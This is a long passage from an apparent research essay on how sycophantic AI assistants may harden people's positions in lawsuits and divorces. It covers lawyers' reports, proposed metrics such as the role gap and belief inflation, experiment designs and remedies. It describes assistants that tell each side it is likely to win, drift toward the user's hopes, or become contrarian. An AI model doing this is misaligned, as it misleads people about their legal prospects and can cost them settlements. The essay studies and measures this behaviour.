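British family lawyers make the same complaint about divorcing couples. In Solicitors Journal's *AI impacts legal disputes during divorce*, Sally Powell of Tees Law says that some clients arrive believing they are "definitely entitled" to certain assets, and that this can cause unnecessary conflict and raise legal fees. Professional Adviser's *Why advisers must warn divorcing clients about AI-generated assumptions* suggests that divorcing people want reassurance as well as quick answers, and that AI provides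 both. The Family Mediation Council's *FMC News Releases* include a November 2026 appeal to separating couples not to rely on chatbots for life-changing decisions.

Some of these complaints concern legal errors rather than sycophancy. Solicitors Journal mentions clients who think that the law requires an equal split of assets, that dividing a pension is as simple as dividing a bank account, or that the divorce rules from before April 2022 still apply. An assistant could give either spouse the same wrong answer, and a shared error need not prevent a settlement. The error could prevent one if the spouse who would gain from an equal split believed the chatbot and the other had better advice.

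American family lawyers also say that AI-generated filings and mistaken arguments create extra work and increase their clients' bills, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Stenlund (2026) in *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor*. An assistant can therefore make a dispute cheaper for one side and more expensive for the other. Suppose the engineer's assistant saves him $12,000 on a trial, but answering his filings there would cost the company an extra $12,000. His minimum rises from $45,000 to $57,000, and the company's maximum rises from $55,000 to $67,000. They can still settle, but the company will have to pay more. But if the company has already spent the extra $12,000 before the talks, it cannot recover that money by settling, so its maximum stays at $55,000 and no settlement range remains.

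Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*, describes a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory by Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service in England and Wales. Byrom warns that sycophantic tools could make people who began in good faith unwilling to compromise. She adds that the tools could affirm domestic abusers and help them produce convincing court documents in large numbers.

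Slaw's *AI and Alternative Dispute Resolution (Are We Ready for AI-DR?)*, a Canadian column about tribunals, similarly argues that chatbots reinforce each party's view of the dispute and that false beliefs about the law can quickly derail talks, especially without a mediator. The column relies partly on Cheng and colleagues' experiments with personal conflicts, and Byrom also relies on research into how these tools affect social judgment. Both warnings therefore apply laboratory findings to legal disputes and are not separate evidence that settlements are failing.

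Slaw also describes a study in which an AI tool defended its answers more forcefully when business consultants checked and challenged them. This is the opposite of giving in to a user, but one assistant could have both faults. It might first agree with the engineer that he has a strong case, then argue him out of his doubts when he mentions the company's evidence.

The column's other, less relevant example is a simulated war game in which none of the AI models ever chose accommodation or surrender. In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining experiments, which are much closer to a settlement negotiation, AI agents reached an agreement more than 90% of the time.

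### Benefits for people in disputes

Some lawyers who warn about chatbots also see uses for them. Solicitors Journal suggests that divorcing clients use them to understand legal terms and prepare questions for a lawyer. Solicitors Journal's *AI in family law* adds that chatbots can keep track of deadlines, help people gather financial documents, and draft emails and texts to a former partner. These uses could make a settlement easier, because complete financial documents reduce the risk that one spouse lacks important information the other has, and a calmer message may keep the talks going.

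Cohen-Sasson's results also allow for some benefit to plaintiffs. If more people sue and the share who win stays the same, the number of winners rises. Some of them may have had good claims they could not have brought without help. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter to people even if they lose, and that having a case dismissed is different from never being able to reach a court.

The survey by JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab gives a wider view of who uses chatbots in disputes, because it did not recruit people through lawyers or courts. Most of the chatbot users surveyed also had another source of help, but they may not have checked the chatbot's answers against it. Slaw cites a study in which only 8% of users double-checked an AI answer.

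### How far to trust the practitioners

Lawyers in several countries and kinds of dispute give similar accounts, though they see the problem from different positions. The British employment firms complain about people suing their clients, while the family lawyers complain about their own clients, whose expectations they can observe more closely. Some clients probably do arrive expecting a better outcome because of what an AI assistant told them.

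Many of these observers, however, compete with assistants. A person who gets free advice from a chatbot may never pay a solicitor or book a mediator, and the Family Mediation Council's other news releases promote mediation and call for public funding of it. These observers therefore have a reason to publicise failures, though their warnings may still be accurate. Byrom has a less obvious commercial interest, but her warning relies on research rather than a count of failed settlements.

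Practitioners also see an unrepresentative group of users. In the JUSTICE survey, about two-thirds of people who had used a chatbot for a dispute had not gone to a solicitor. Someone who asks a chatbot about an offer, learns it is fair and accepts it may never meet a lawyer. A client who rejects a good offer because of a chatbot's advice is much more memorable. Lawyers could hear mostly about the harm even if assistants helped more people to settle than they hindered.

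Practitioners also cannot compare these clients with similar people who did not use an assistant. Clients were unrealistic before chatbots existed. In the Californian cases that Kiser and colleagues studied from that time, 61% of plaintiffs did no better at trial than the offer they had refused. A stubborn client who now quotes ChatGPT might once have quoted a friend or a website. Such a client may also have decided to fight before consulting the assistant, then kept asking until it agreed.

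A disagreement between a lawyer and a client does not show that the client is wrong. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that plaintiffs' lawyers can be overconfident themselves, and a lawyer on a contingency fee may gain from a settlement that is worth less to the client than a trial. If an assistant correctly pointed this out to the engineer and he rejected the offer, his lawyer might describe him as another client with unrealistic expectations.

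## How to measure the harm and test for it

No study seems to have followed an assistant's advice through to a settlement or an impasse, so the measures, predictions and experiments below are proposals. Researchers have already tried parts of them, such as swapping the sides of a dispute, recording people's beliefs before and after a chat, and randomly assigning AI help to people who were bargaining.

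### Belief inflation

Let P be a party's estimate of their own chance of winning, and N the neutral estimate of the same chance. The party's overestimate is P − N, or zero if P is below N. Then:

belief inflation = overestimate after the chat − overestimate before it

Suppose the engineer puts his chances at 60% before a chat and 72% after it. During the chat he learns of a real legal rule that helps him, which raises the neutral estimate from 50% to 54%. His overestimate has grown from 10 points to 18, so the chat inflated his belief by 8 points rather than the full 12 that it rose. If he had gone from 40% to 50% while the neutral estimate stayed at 50%, the inflation would be zero, because the assistant would only have corrected his pessimism.

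Estimates can also change without an assistant, so researchers should subtract the average change in a similar group that did not use one. The same calculation works for the expected award, measured in dollars.

Christian and Mazor obtained neutral answers from a model by replacing "my side" and "their side" with random letters, as in "Person D's side". Researchers could do the same with a legal file, or give it to several lawyers without telling them who wants the forecast. Even a neutral forecaster can misjudge the law, so averaging several forecasts is safer than relying on one.

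It is harder to decide how much weight an assistant should give to the user's opinion. The engineer worked at the company for years, so his belief that his manager lied may count as some evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than is justified by treating that belief as evidence, and says nobody has settled how much movement is justified.

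Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *BASIL*. They ask a model to estimate the same probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If the estimate shifts more for the user than for the third party, they count the extra shift as sycophancy. In a lawsuit, some of that extra shift could be legitimate, since the engineer knows more about his dismissal than a stranger does.

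They also check whether a model's final probability follows from its own earlier answers. Suppose a model puts the engineer's chances at 50%, and estimates that a memo would exist in 60% of the cases he would win and 40% of those he would lose. Once the memo turns up, its answer should be 60%. If it gives 70% when the engineer is asking, that is 10 points higher than its earlier answers imply. Neither check requires knowing the right answer, so both can be used while a dispute is still open. Atwell and colleagues tried them on forecasts of how negotiations and other conversations would end, but not on lawsuits.

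### The role gap

If an assistant tells the plaintiff that the chance of winning is Ap, and tells the defendant that the defendant's chance is Ad, then:

role gap = Ap + Ad − 1

An assistant that tells each side it has a 66% chance of winning has a role gap of 0.66 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.32. If both parties believed it, the difference between their forecasts in the condition for a trial would also be 0.32. The engineer and his company can settle only if their forecasts differ by no more than 0.30, so they would have no settlement range. With the same costs and an award of $50,000, the limit would be 0.60, and the same assistant would not prevent a settlement.

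The role gap does not show whose chances the assistant exaggerated. If the neutral estimate is 50%, each side has heard a figure 16 points too high. If it is 66% for the plaintiff, the plaintiff got a fair answer and the defendant's answer accounts for the whole gap. A negative role gap means the assistant gave at least one side too low an estimate of its chances.

Testers should measure the gap twice, once with the complete file given to both sides and once with each side giving only its own account. This would separate the effect of the user's role from that of one-sided information. *DLawBench* could supply the client's account of each case, but someone would have to write the opponent's. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, who designed it, point out that a test containing only the client's version cannot show whether a model checked the story.

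The tester should also ask for a candid private forecast. A model told to act as the engineer's lawyer may slant its answer because of that instruction, as in Cho and colleagues' experiment.

Many replies will contain a phrase such as "a strong case" instead of a number. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) converts such phrases into probabilities. Two other models read the reply and estimate what someone who wrote it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. A price of 70 cents means 70%. The models do the same for the user's message. The score then measures, in log-odds, how far the reply moves when the user's apparent belief moves. A score of 20 means the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user. Zero means it does not follow the user, and a negative score means it moves the other way.

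Among leading models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When users assigned a task instead of asking a question, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. At a score of 28, a user who sounds 90% sure instead of 50% sure would move the confidence expressed in a reply from 50% to about 65%. At a score of 70, it would move to about 82%. The test used general factual claims rather than users' own lawsuits, so the scores may not carry over to legal disputes. But a party who asks for a demand letter is assigning a task, so a test of the role gap that uses only questions could miss most of the problem.

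The test should also use the same product that the parties use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 moral conflicts, each told from both people's points of view, and counted how often a model told both people they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of conflicts through its programming interface, which developers use, but in 43% through its public chat site. Taken together, however, the study's measures generally showed more sycophancy in the public versions, so a test through the programming interface could either overstate or understate the sycophancy that parties encounter.

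Results also go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of GPT-5 through the same interface about two months apart and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. Reports of a role gap therefore need to include the test date as well as the model's name.

### Impasses and their cost

The added impasse rate is the share of disputes that fail to settle with an agreeable assistant, minus the share that fail in a comparison group:

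added impasse rate = impasse rate with the assistant − impasse rate without it

If 30% of disputes fail with the assistant and 20% fail without it, the added failure rate is 10 percentage points. A comparison with people who had no assistant measures the whole effect of using one, including easier drafting and better information. Isolating the effect of sycophancy requires a comparison with people who had a neutral assistant.

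Multiplying the added rate by what the two sides would have saved by settling gives the avoidable cost:

avoidable cost per dispute = added impasse rate × joint cost of a trial

Ten more impasses in every 100 disputes, at $30,000 each, cost $300,000, or $3,000 per dispute. The calculation excludes the award, which only moves money from one side to the other, but includes the cost of delay. If an assistant also delayed settlement by two months in another 20 of the 100 disputes, at a combined cost to both sides of $2,500 a month, that would add $1,000 per dispute. The total leaves out the court's costs, any public benefit from a ruling, and lawsuits that nobody would have filed without an assistant. Researchers should count those lawsuits separately.

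These are joint costs, and a party who is considering an offer will care more about their own. For a plaintiff who refuses an offer:

expected loss = offer − (neutral chance of winning × award − plaintiff's trial costs)

Suppose the company offers $50,000 and the neutral estimate is 50%. A trial is worth $35,000 to the engineer, so refusing costs him $15,000 on average. It also costs the company $15,000, because it expects to pay $65,000 instead of $50,000. The two losses add up to the $30,000 cost of the trial. At an offer of $40,000, refusing would cost the engineer only $5,000 and the company $25,000, so most of the loss from one party's overconfidence can fall on the other party.

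Researchers can instead subtract what the engineer actually received, as Kiser and colleagues roughly did with Californian cases. He would be $65,000 worse off than with the settlement if he lost, and $35,000 better off if he won. This version needs no neutral estimate, but the result in any single case depends mostly on luck, so only an average over many cases is informative.

### The preference test

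The role gap shows what happens when the other side asks, while Stanford Law School's test keeps the facts fixed and varies only what the user hopes to hear. For example, a tester could ask the assistant to assess the letter from Graciela Dela Torre's lawyer twice, once with a hint that the user hopes the letter is wrong and once without. The tester compares the assistant's conclusions, confidence, cited authorities, treatment of unfavourable law and recommended action, because it could keep its conclusion and still leave out the cases that go against the user.

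The tester then changes a fact that should matter, such as whether she signed the release, and checks that the answer changes. In the engineer's case, the changed fact is a written warning in his personnel file, and invented figures for his chance of winning show why the test needs both parts.

| Type of assistant | No hint | User hopes to win | No hint, and no warning in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
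| Sound | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Agreeable | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Contrarian | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Always gloomy | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The gloomy assistant ignores both the user's hopes and the evidence, so only the change of fact exposes it. The contrarian and agreeable assistants both fail because their answers depend on what the user wants. GPT-4.1 became contrarian when Christian and Mazor told it not to be sycophantic, and began to favour the other party to the dispute.

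Stanford Law School also counts a refusal to engage as an answer, because otherwise an assistant could pass by declining to comment whenever a user seemed hopeful. The tester should repeat each version many times and run whole conversations, because a system may answer one question well and still drift towards the user's view over twenty questions.

The hint must not contain new facts. For example, if a user writes that she hopes the letter is wrong because she never saw the last page of the agreement, she has given the assistant a reason to change its answer.

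Testers should also run the test both with and without the assistant's memory of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement, but *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalization's effect on a model's independence depends on the model's role. A result from casual conversation may therefore not hold for an assistant acting as an adviser.

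### Predictions that could prove false

If sycophancy blocks settlements by raising forecasts, we can use the condition for a trial to predict where it does the most damage. The table shows how many points of confidence the engineer can gain before his settlement range disappears.

| Situation | Points of extra confidence that end the range |
|---|---|
| Original case, with joint trial costs of $30,000 | 10 |
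| Joint trial costs of $50,000 | 30 |
| Joint trial costs of $22,000 | 2 |
| The company also becomes 6 points more confident | 4 |
| The loser pays both sides' costs | About 3 |

The added impasse rate should therefore be highest where the settlement range is already narrow. An assistant that adds 5 points would cause an impasse when joint costs are $22,000, but not when they are $30,000 or $50,000. The effect should also be small in disputes that were never going to settle, because they have no settlement range for the assistant to remove. Finding the same added impasse rate at every level of costs would count against the theory and suggest that the assistant causes impasses in some other way, perhaps by making people angry.

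Impasses should also be more common when both sides use agreeable assistants than when only one does. The size of the increase depends on how close other disputes are to the limit. If their remaining room is spread evenly between 0 and 40 points, one assistant that adds 6 points eliminates the bargaining range in 15% of disputes, and two eliminate it in 30%. If every dispute has exactly 10 points of room, one assistant eliminates the range in none of them and two eliminate it in all of them.

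*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) found that giving every simulated party the same strategy, such as competing, had more extreme effects than giving it to one party. This is only a loose precedent for the prediction, because the parties were AI agents following instructions, not people whose beliefs had changed. The prediction applies only to assistants that inflate forecasts. If ordinary assistants moderate their users' views, as Conlon and Schwardmann found, a second assistant should make settlement easier.

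Loser-pays rules should increase the effect, since they leave the engineer 3 points of room instead of 10. But they also add risk, which encourages settlement. If impasses did not rise more under these rules, researchers would need to know how cautious the parties were before rejecting the theory.

The prediction about timing rests on the 1995 motorcycle experiment, not on the condition for a trial. Students who knew their side before reading the file reached more impasses, so advice should do more harm before a party reads the file than afterwards. If an assistant has told the engineer he was the victim of retaliation, he may look for evidence of it in every document. But advice could instead do more harm afterwards, because someone who has read the file can give the assistant a slanted description of it and may get better arguments back than someone who has not. A fair test would give the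 assistant the same information in both groups and leave the same interval between the chat and the forecast, so that the advice is equally fresh.

Finally, if beliefs rather than savings cause the extra impasses, those impasses should remain when the cost of a trial is fixed. With that cost fixed, an assistant that only drafts documents and offers no opinion should cause no extra impasses. If the extra impasses disappear once costs are fixed, they came from cheaper drafting, not sycophancy.

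### The decisive experiment

The most informative test would have pairs of people bargain over a lawsuit for real money. Chance would decide whether both members of a pair got an agreeable assistant, a neutral one or none. It could run as follows:

1. Each participant learns which side they are on and reads the file.
2. They estimate the chance of winning and the likely award, and name a fair settlement.
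3. They spend ten minutes with their assistant, or with their own notes if they have none.
4. They answer the same questions again.
5. They bargain for up to half an hour. Without a settlement, each pays a fixed fee and the case goes to a verdict.

The stakes could copy the engineer's case on a small scale, with an award of $20 and a fee of $3 each. Before the experiment, a panel of, say, 50 lawyers who represent neither side would read each file and decide who should win. A pair that failed to settle would get the decision of one panel member drawn at random. If 25 of the 50 favoured the plaintiff, the plaintiff's true chance of winning would be exactly 50%, so the experiment would have a neutral estimate known to be correct. The experiment would use several different files, because much of the earlier research relies on a single case.

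Participants need a reason to give honest forecasts. One method pays $5 minus $5 times the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Someone who believes their chance of winning is 60% earns $3.80 on average by forecasting 60%, and $3.35 by forecasting 90%. A plaintiff might still enter a low forecast as insurance against losing. Researchers can prevent this by tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to pay for the forecast or for the bargain.

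Most of these parts have precedents. Conlon and Schwardmann also had three groups, and they varied the model underlying their chatbots, which guards against results peculiar to one product. Ibrahim and colleagues checked that their agreeable and neutral chatbots behaved as intended by analysing the text and asking participants. A bargaining experiment could also check each assistant's role gap. The talks could follow *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, in which the parties had to take turns writing in a chat window.

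Another study shows why every group should give a forecast at the start. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. The groups that received advice stated a preference beforehand, but the control group did not. Stating a preference can commit people to it, so the groups differed in more than the advice. The study found that neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money, so the effect on bargaining may also be small.

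The size of the effect determines how many pairs the experiment needs. If p and q are the two impasse rates, the number of pairs per group is approximately

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 pairs.

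| Impasse rates to tell apart | Pairs needed per group |
|---|---|
| 6% and 28%, as in the 1995 timing experiment | About 42 |
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,090 |

Three groups of 290 pairs require 1,740 people. To compare every group with every other and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the researchers need about 390 pairs per group. Pairs are the unit of analysis because the two members of a pair share one outcome. Each person's forecast is separate until the talks begin, so the experiment would detect much smaller changes in belief. If individual changes in forecast have a standard deviation of 20 points, 580 people per group are enough to detect an average difference of a little over 3 points.

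Testing the other predictions takes more people. To find out whether the assistant's effect is 10 points larger in narrow ranges than in wide ones, researchers need roughly four times as many pairs. They could recruit fewer people by having each person bargain over several short disputes, but people flattered in one dispute may carry their confidence into the next.

An assistant explicitly instructed to agree may also be more sycophantic than the ones people use. A fourth group with an ordinary commercial assistant would show how much of the harm occurs in practice, but it would require another 290 pairs.

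Researchers should analyse every pair in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if a participant ignored the assistant. Zhu and colleagues did this with their 243 bargainers, who often changed or overrode the AI's suggestions. When they adjusted for people who did not use an AI that could negotiate for them, the estimated individual gain was about 1.5 times as large. Researchers should also account for dropouts. Batista and Griffiths lost far more people from one group than from another, and in a bargaining experiment, a participant's leaving in anger may itself be the kind of impasse the researchers want to measure.

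The forecasts and impasses together would show which step of the suspected harm fails, if one does:

- If both rise with the agreeable assistant but not with the neutral one, sycophancy is the likely cause.
- If impasses rise equally with both assistants, having an adviser hardens people whether or not it flatters them.
- If forecasts rise but impasses do not, the settlement range was wide enough to absorb the change, and the harm may be limited to who gets more of the money.
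- If impasses rise without any change in forecasts, the answers about a fair settlement may explain why.

### Field tests

Laboratory disputes cannot reproduce the loss of a job or months of exchanging letters. Researchers can study real disputes when a popular assistant changes abruptly, because many people then start getting different advice on a date they did not choose. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks ideal because OpenAI did not announce it in advance.

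Unfortunately, the update lasted only about four days. About 4,500 federal civil cases end in that time, based on U.S. Courts' figures. If a tenth of disputes involved the updated model and it raised their impasse rate by 10 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only 1 point. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21%, for example, would take about 25,600 disputes before the update and as many after it. Most parties also take longer than four days to answer an offer.

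A longer-lasting change came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the chat interface, so failed settlements among ChatGPT users should have become somewhat rarer. But GPT-5 also differed in ability, which could affect drafting and legal accuracy. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI also temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash, so the people most attached to it could keep using it, and they may be the ones it influences most.

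Researchers could also compare places where access to chatbots differs. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy, during its temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, with those in France or Portugal. Researchers could study settlements the same way, by subtracting the change in the comparison country from the change in Italy. The result would reflect the loss of drafting help as well as the loss of flattery, and few people may have been using chatbots for disputes that early. Users in the two countries may also differ, as *Beyond Code* acknowledges about its developers.

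Releasing a new tool gradually would allow a better-planned test. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that the tool changed the petitions but not their success. A legal-aid service could introduce an assistant region by region and measure settlements as well as the style of people's letters.

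Researchers could also use court records of settlement offers, which cover many disputes. They could check how often people who refused an offer ended up with a worse result, before and after chatbots spread, and compare people with and without lawyers. If that share rose from 50% to 57% among people without lawyers and from 50% to 53% among the others, the first group's additional rise would be 4 percentage points. This could understate the effect of chatbots, because clients with lawyers use them too. It could also overstate the effect of sycophancy, because chatbots make drafting easier and so may help more weak cases reach trial.

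The two groups might also have been drifting apart already. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that some online communities had been diverging before ChatGPT existed, at rates close to the effects under study. Researchers should therefore examine several earlier years and repeat the calculation with false start dates, which should show no effect.

Records would be much more useful if they included beliefs. Before a mediation, each side could give a forecast that neither the mediator nor the opponent sees, and say whether an assistant helped form it. These forecasts would directly measure the gap between the parties' beliefs, including in disputes that settle. They would not show that assistants caused the gap, because people who are already confident may be more or less likely to consult one.

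A randomised field test would solve that problem. It would be wrong to give real litigants a flattering assistant, but a mediation service could offer a neutral one to a random half of its users and leave the others to use whatever they normally would. Many would ignore the offer. If 30% accepted it, and the neutral assistant lowered their impasse rate by 10 percentage points, the rate for the whole group would fall by only 3 points. Detecting a fall in the impasse rate from 30% to 27% would take about 3,550 disputes in each group, so several mediation services would probably have to take part.

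## Ways to reduce the distortion

The best-tested remedy is to have people write down the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining, which takes a few minutes. Babcock and colleagues asked students to do this in their 1997 experiment with the motorcycle case. An AI assistant could easily ask its user to do the same, but the exercise seems to work less well outside the classroom.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

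Both members of 23 pairs did the exercise after reading the file, and the other 26 pairs did not.

| Result | No exercise | Both sides listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached an impasse | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average bidding rounds before settling | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Combined legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Only ten pairs failed to settle, nine of which had not done the exercise, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The data are consistent with the exercise reducing the failure rate by about 10 to 50 percentage points.

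The original instructions, which Stark and Milyavsky reproduce, asked the students for a list but also said that plaintiffs' answers in earlier experiments were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. A plaintiff could have lowered a forecast because of that figure, without thinking about the case.

The exercise still removed the gap in predicted awards when Stark and Milyavsky used less suggestive instructions. Without the exercise, the plaintiff's side predicted awards $8,172 higher than the defendant's side did, and with it, $3,065 lower. However, based on the standard errors, chance alone would produce a change this large about 7% of the time. The gap between the two sides' views of a fair settlement shrank by less than $700.

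To reduce bias in judgments of fairness, Stark and Milyavsky suggest imagining the dispute from the opponent's position. The driver's lawyer might consider why a motorcyclist with real injuries would wait two months to see a doctor. In other settings, such exercises have made people's views of fair pay and fair shares less selfish. But in *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, a study Stark and Milyavsky cite, participants said that a smaller share would be fair for them and then took more.

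Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that practising lawyers did not become less confident when they thought of reasons for failure. An engineer who has lost his job may also respond more like those lawyers than like the students.

### Why warnings and disclaimers do little

Simply telling people about the bias does not seem to help. Babcock and Loewenstein review an earlier experiment in which researchers told the parties about the bias without asking them to list anything. Neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. The informed parties expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

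Spamann's reminder to answer as a neutral observer narrowed the gap between the two sides' predictions only from 31 percentage points to 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also seems to have moved both sides in the same direction, which does not bring their forecasts closer together. In the two semesters when half the class saw the reminder, 42% of those who saw it predicted a government win, compared with 24% of the rest.

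In *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment*, Frenkel and Stark (2016) ask whether training as a mediator makes lawyers less partisan. Mediators routinely consider alternative scenarios and take other people's perspectives. Frenkel and Stark conclude from earlier research that practising these habits works better than learning that biases exist.

A disclaimer under the chat window saying that the assistant tends to agree with its users will probably do little to improve their forecasts, because it only informs them. In the experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a real dispute, warning banners did not reduce the chatbot's influence. A disclaimer might even give the engineer a new reason to dismiss the company's position, if he decides that its managers, rather than he, have been listening to a flattering chatbot.

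Asking users a question they have to answer is more promising than showing them a disclaimer, which demands no effort. Slaw describes experiments on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopted an AI system's suggestions without examining them, especially when the answer was fluent and confident and demanded little effort.

### What a better answer would contain

Suppose the engineer tells an assistant that the company dismissed him for reporting a safety fault and that his manager had always praised his work. The company has offered $45,000, and he asks whether to hold out for more. An agreeable assistant might call the offer an insult and draft a refusal.

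A better assistant would first ask a dismissed employee what the company's lawyer would call the best reason for dismissing him. If he replied that he had missed two deadlines and got an email about them, the assistant would ask to see the email and the dismissal letter. It would then distinguish his account from what is in the documents.

| Point | The engineer's account | The documents |
|---|---|---|
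| Safety report | He sent it a week before his dismissal | His email confirms the date |
| Quality of his work | His manager always praised it | A good annual review, then a warning about two deadlines |
| Reason for dismissal | The company was punishing him | The letter cites the deadlines and does not mention the report |
| Treatment of colleagues | Nobody else lost a job over deadlines | None so far |

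The assistant then looks for a base rate, the share of similar claims that succeed. If employees win 45% of comparable trials, it might put his chances between 40% and 55%, since some of his documents support his claim and others weaken it. With an award of $100,000 and costs of $15,000, a trial would be worth between $25,000 and $40,000 to him. The assistant could tell him that refusing $45,000 pays on average only if his chance of winning is above 60%, and that it estimates a lower chance. It could add that the company may have documents neither of them has seen.

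All these figures are invented. The share of trials that employees win is only a starting point for a real base rate, because trials are not a random sample of disputes. The range should also be wide, since most cases remained uncertain even with Lera and colleagues' statistical model, which used the court filings.

The engineer names the company's best argument before the assistant supplies any, because the students in the experiments wrote their own lists and a machine's list may not work as well. Since he can't list arguments he doesn't know, the assistant should then add the ones employers usually make. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot similarly mentioned points people had overlooked, and it moderated their decisions.

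The assistant could also do some of the arithmetic. Spamann cites an experiment by Mark Schweizer (2018) that eliminated the bias by asking people for the inputs to a Bayesian calculation one at a time and then showing them the result. Suppose the engineer initially puts his chance of winning at 60%, and thinks a warning like his would exist in 30% of the cases he would win and 60% of those he would lose. His chance of winning is then 43%. He may have expected the warning to matter much less, but he can't easily accuse the assistant of taking the company's side, because he supplied every input.

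Developers can make an assistant less affirming with written instructions, as Bergen and Kraus did with their chatbot, but nobody has shown that such instructions lead to more settlements.

### Loyalty and candid advice

Lawyers' professional rules distinguish loyalty to a client's interests from agreement with the client's beliefs. This distinction addresses an objection that a party to a dispute may raise, that the other side already has people to argue against them and their own adviser should be loyal. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, on which US states base their own rules, requires lawyers to use independent judgment and give candid advice. The official commentary adds that a lawyer should not hold back because the client will find the advice unpleasant.

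The rule does not bind an AI assistant, but its reasoning also applies there. Believing that his chances are 72% when they are really 50% does not serve the engineer's interest in getting a good result, because it may prevent him from reaching a settlement.

The assistant can be candid without pushing the engineer to settle. Under Model Rule 1.2, that decision belongs to the client, who may care about things other than money. The engineer might want a judge to say publicly that the company was wrong. If a trial is worth $35,000 to him and the company offers $45,000, the assistant can tell him that seeking a public ruling will cost him about $10,000 on average, and he can decide whether it is worth that much. Some disputes should end in a trial because no settlement would suit both sides, even if each judged the case accurately.

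The assistant can also give the user a frank forecast while arguing his side to the other party. It can tell the engineer that his chances are about 50% and still write the company a forceful letter demanding $80,000. The letter could still distort his beliefs, because the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study came to believe their side's case while preparing it. The assistant should therefore give the forecast before it drafts the letter and repeat the figure when he has to answer an offer.

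### Keeping the user's hopes out of the forecast

A developer could have a second copy of the model make the forecast without knowing which party is the user. The assistant would replace the parties' names with neutral labels and pass the file to the copy, which would estimate the chance of each outcome. Christian and Mazor tried a version of this with everyday disputes. Letting a model consult a copy that did not know the user's side reduced the bias, while telling the model to ignore the user's side did not work reliably.

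Blinding has limits in a lawsuit. A file of the engineer's emails and his own summary makes it obvious who is asking. Even if it didn't, the second copy would still have only his side of the story. The first copy could also undo the benefit by reporting the 50% and adding that his case is stronger than most, so the product should show him the blind forecast directly.

Developers could address the problem in training by rewarding the model for forecasts that change with the facts but not with the user's hopes. Stanford Law School proposes that developers hold back any model that fails its preference test, retrain it, and keep watching for the fault after release. Neither proposal has produced results so far.

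Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since Naveed and Fain's participants gave their lowest ratings to the most accurate chatbot. Stanford Law School suggests that a policy statement the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 could put pressure on developers. Under the statement, a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model towards goals that users did not ask for. The statement is mainly about state AI laws and never mentions sycophancy, so its application to sycophancy is Stanford Law School's inference.

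Training against sycophancy can also make an assistant too sceptical. Suppose the neutral estimate of the engineer's chances is 60%, but the assistant tells him 45%. He will now accept anything above $30,000. If the company offers $32,000, he will take it and end up $13,000 worse off on average than if he had gone to trial. A study that counted only impasses would record this as a success. Stanford Law School considers automatic disagreement as serious a defect as automatic agreement. Anthropic reported slightly more "wet blanket" replies from a less sycophantic model, which suggests that the risk is real.

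If only one side examines its weaknesses, that side could also end up at a disadvantage. In the 1997 experiment, both parties listed their weaknesses, so neither gained an advantage. If the engineer's assistant makes him examine the weaknesses in his case while the company's managers remain overconfident, the two sides may well settle, but on the company's terms. The assistant should also ask him about the weaknesses in the company's case, particularly when he seems too pessimistic.

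### Referring users to a lawyer

An assistant could also slow down or stop when a mistake would be hard to undo. Stanford Law School divides a legal conversation into four stages: the assistant explains the law in light of the user's facts, applies it to the user's case, changes its assessment to suit the user, and recommends an action or drafts a document. Sycophancy begins at the third stage and makes the fourth more likely.

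The same author earlier proposed fixed refusals that no user could override. The newer design keeps general information available and adds two triggers. Before making a personal recommendation or drafting something for the user to file or sign, the assistant asks for missing facts, separates claims from records, raises counterarguments and states how confident it is. When the user mentions a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment against them or an existing lawyer, the assistant stops and refers them to a lawyer. Graciela Dela Torre's conversation would have set off both triggers.

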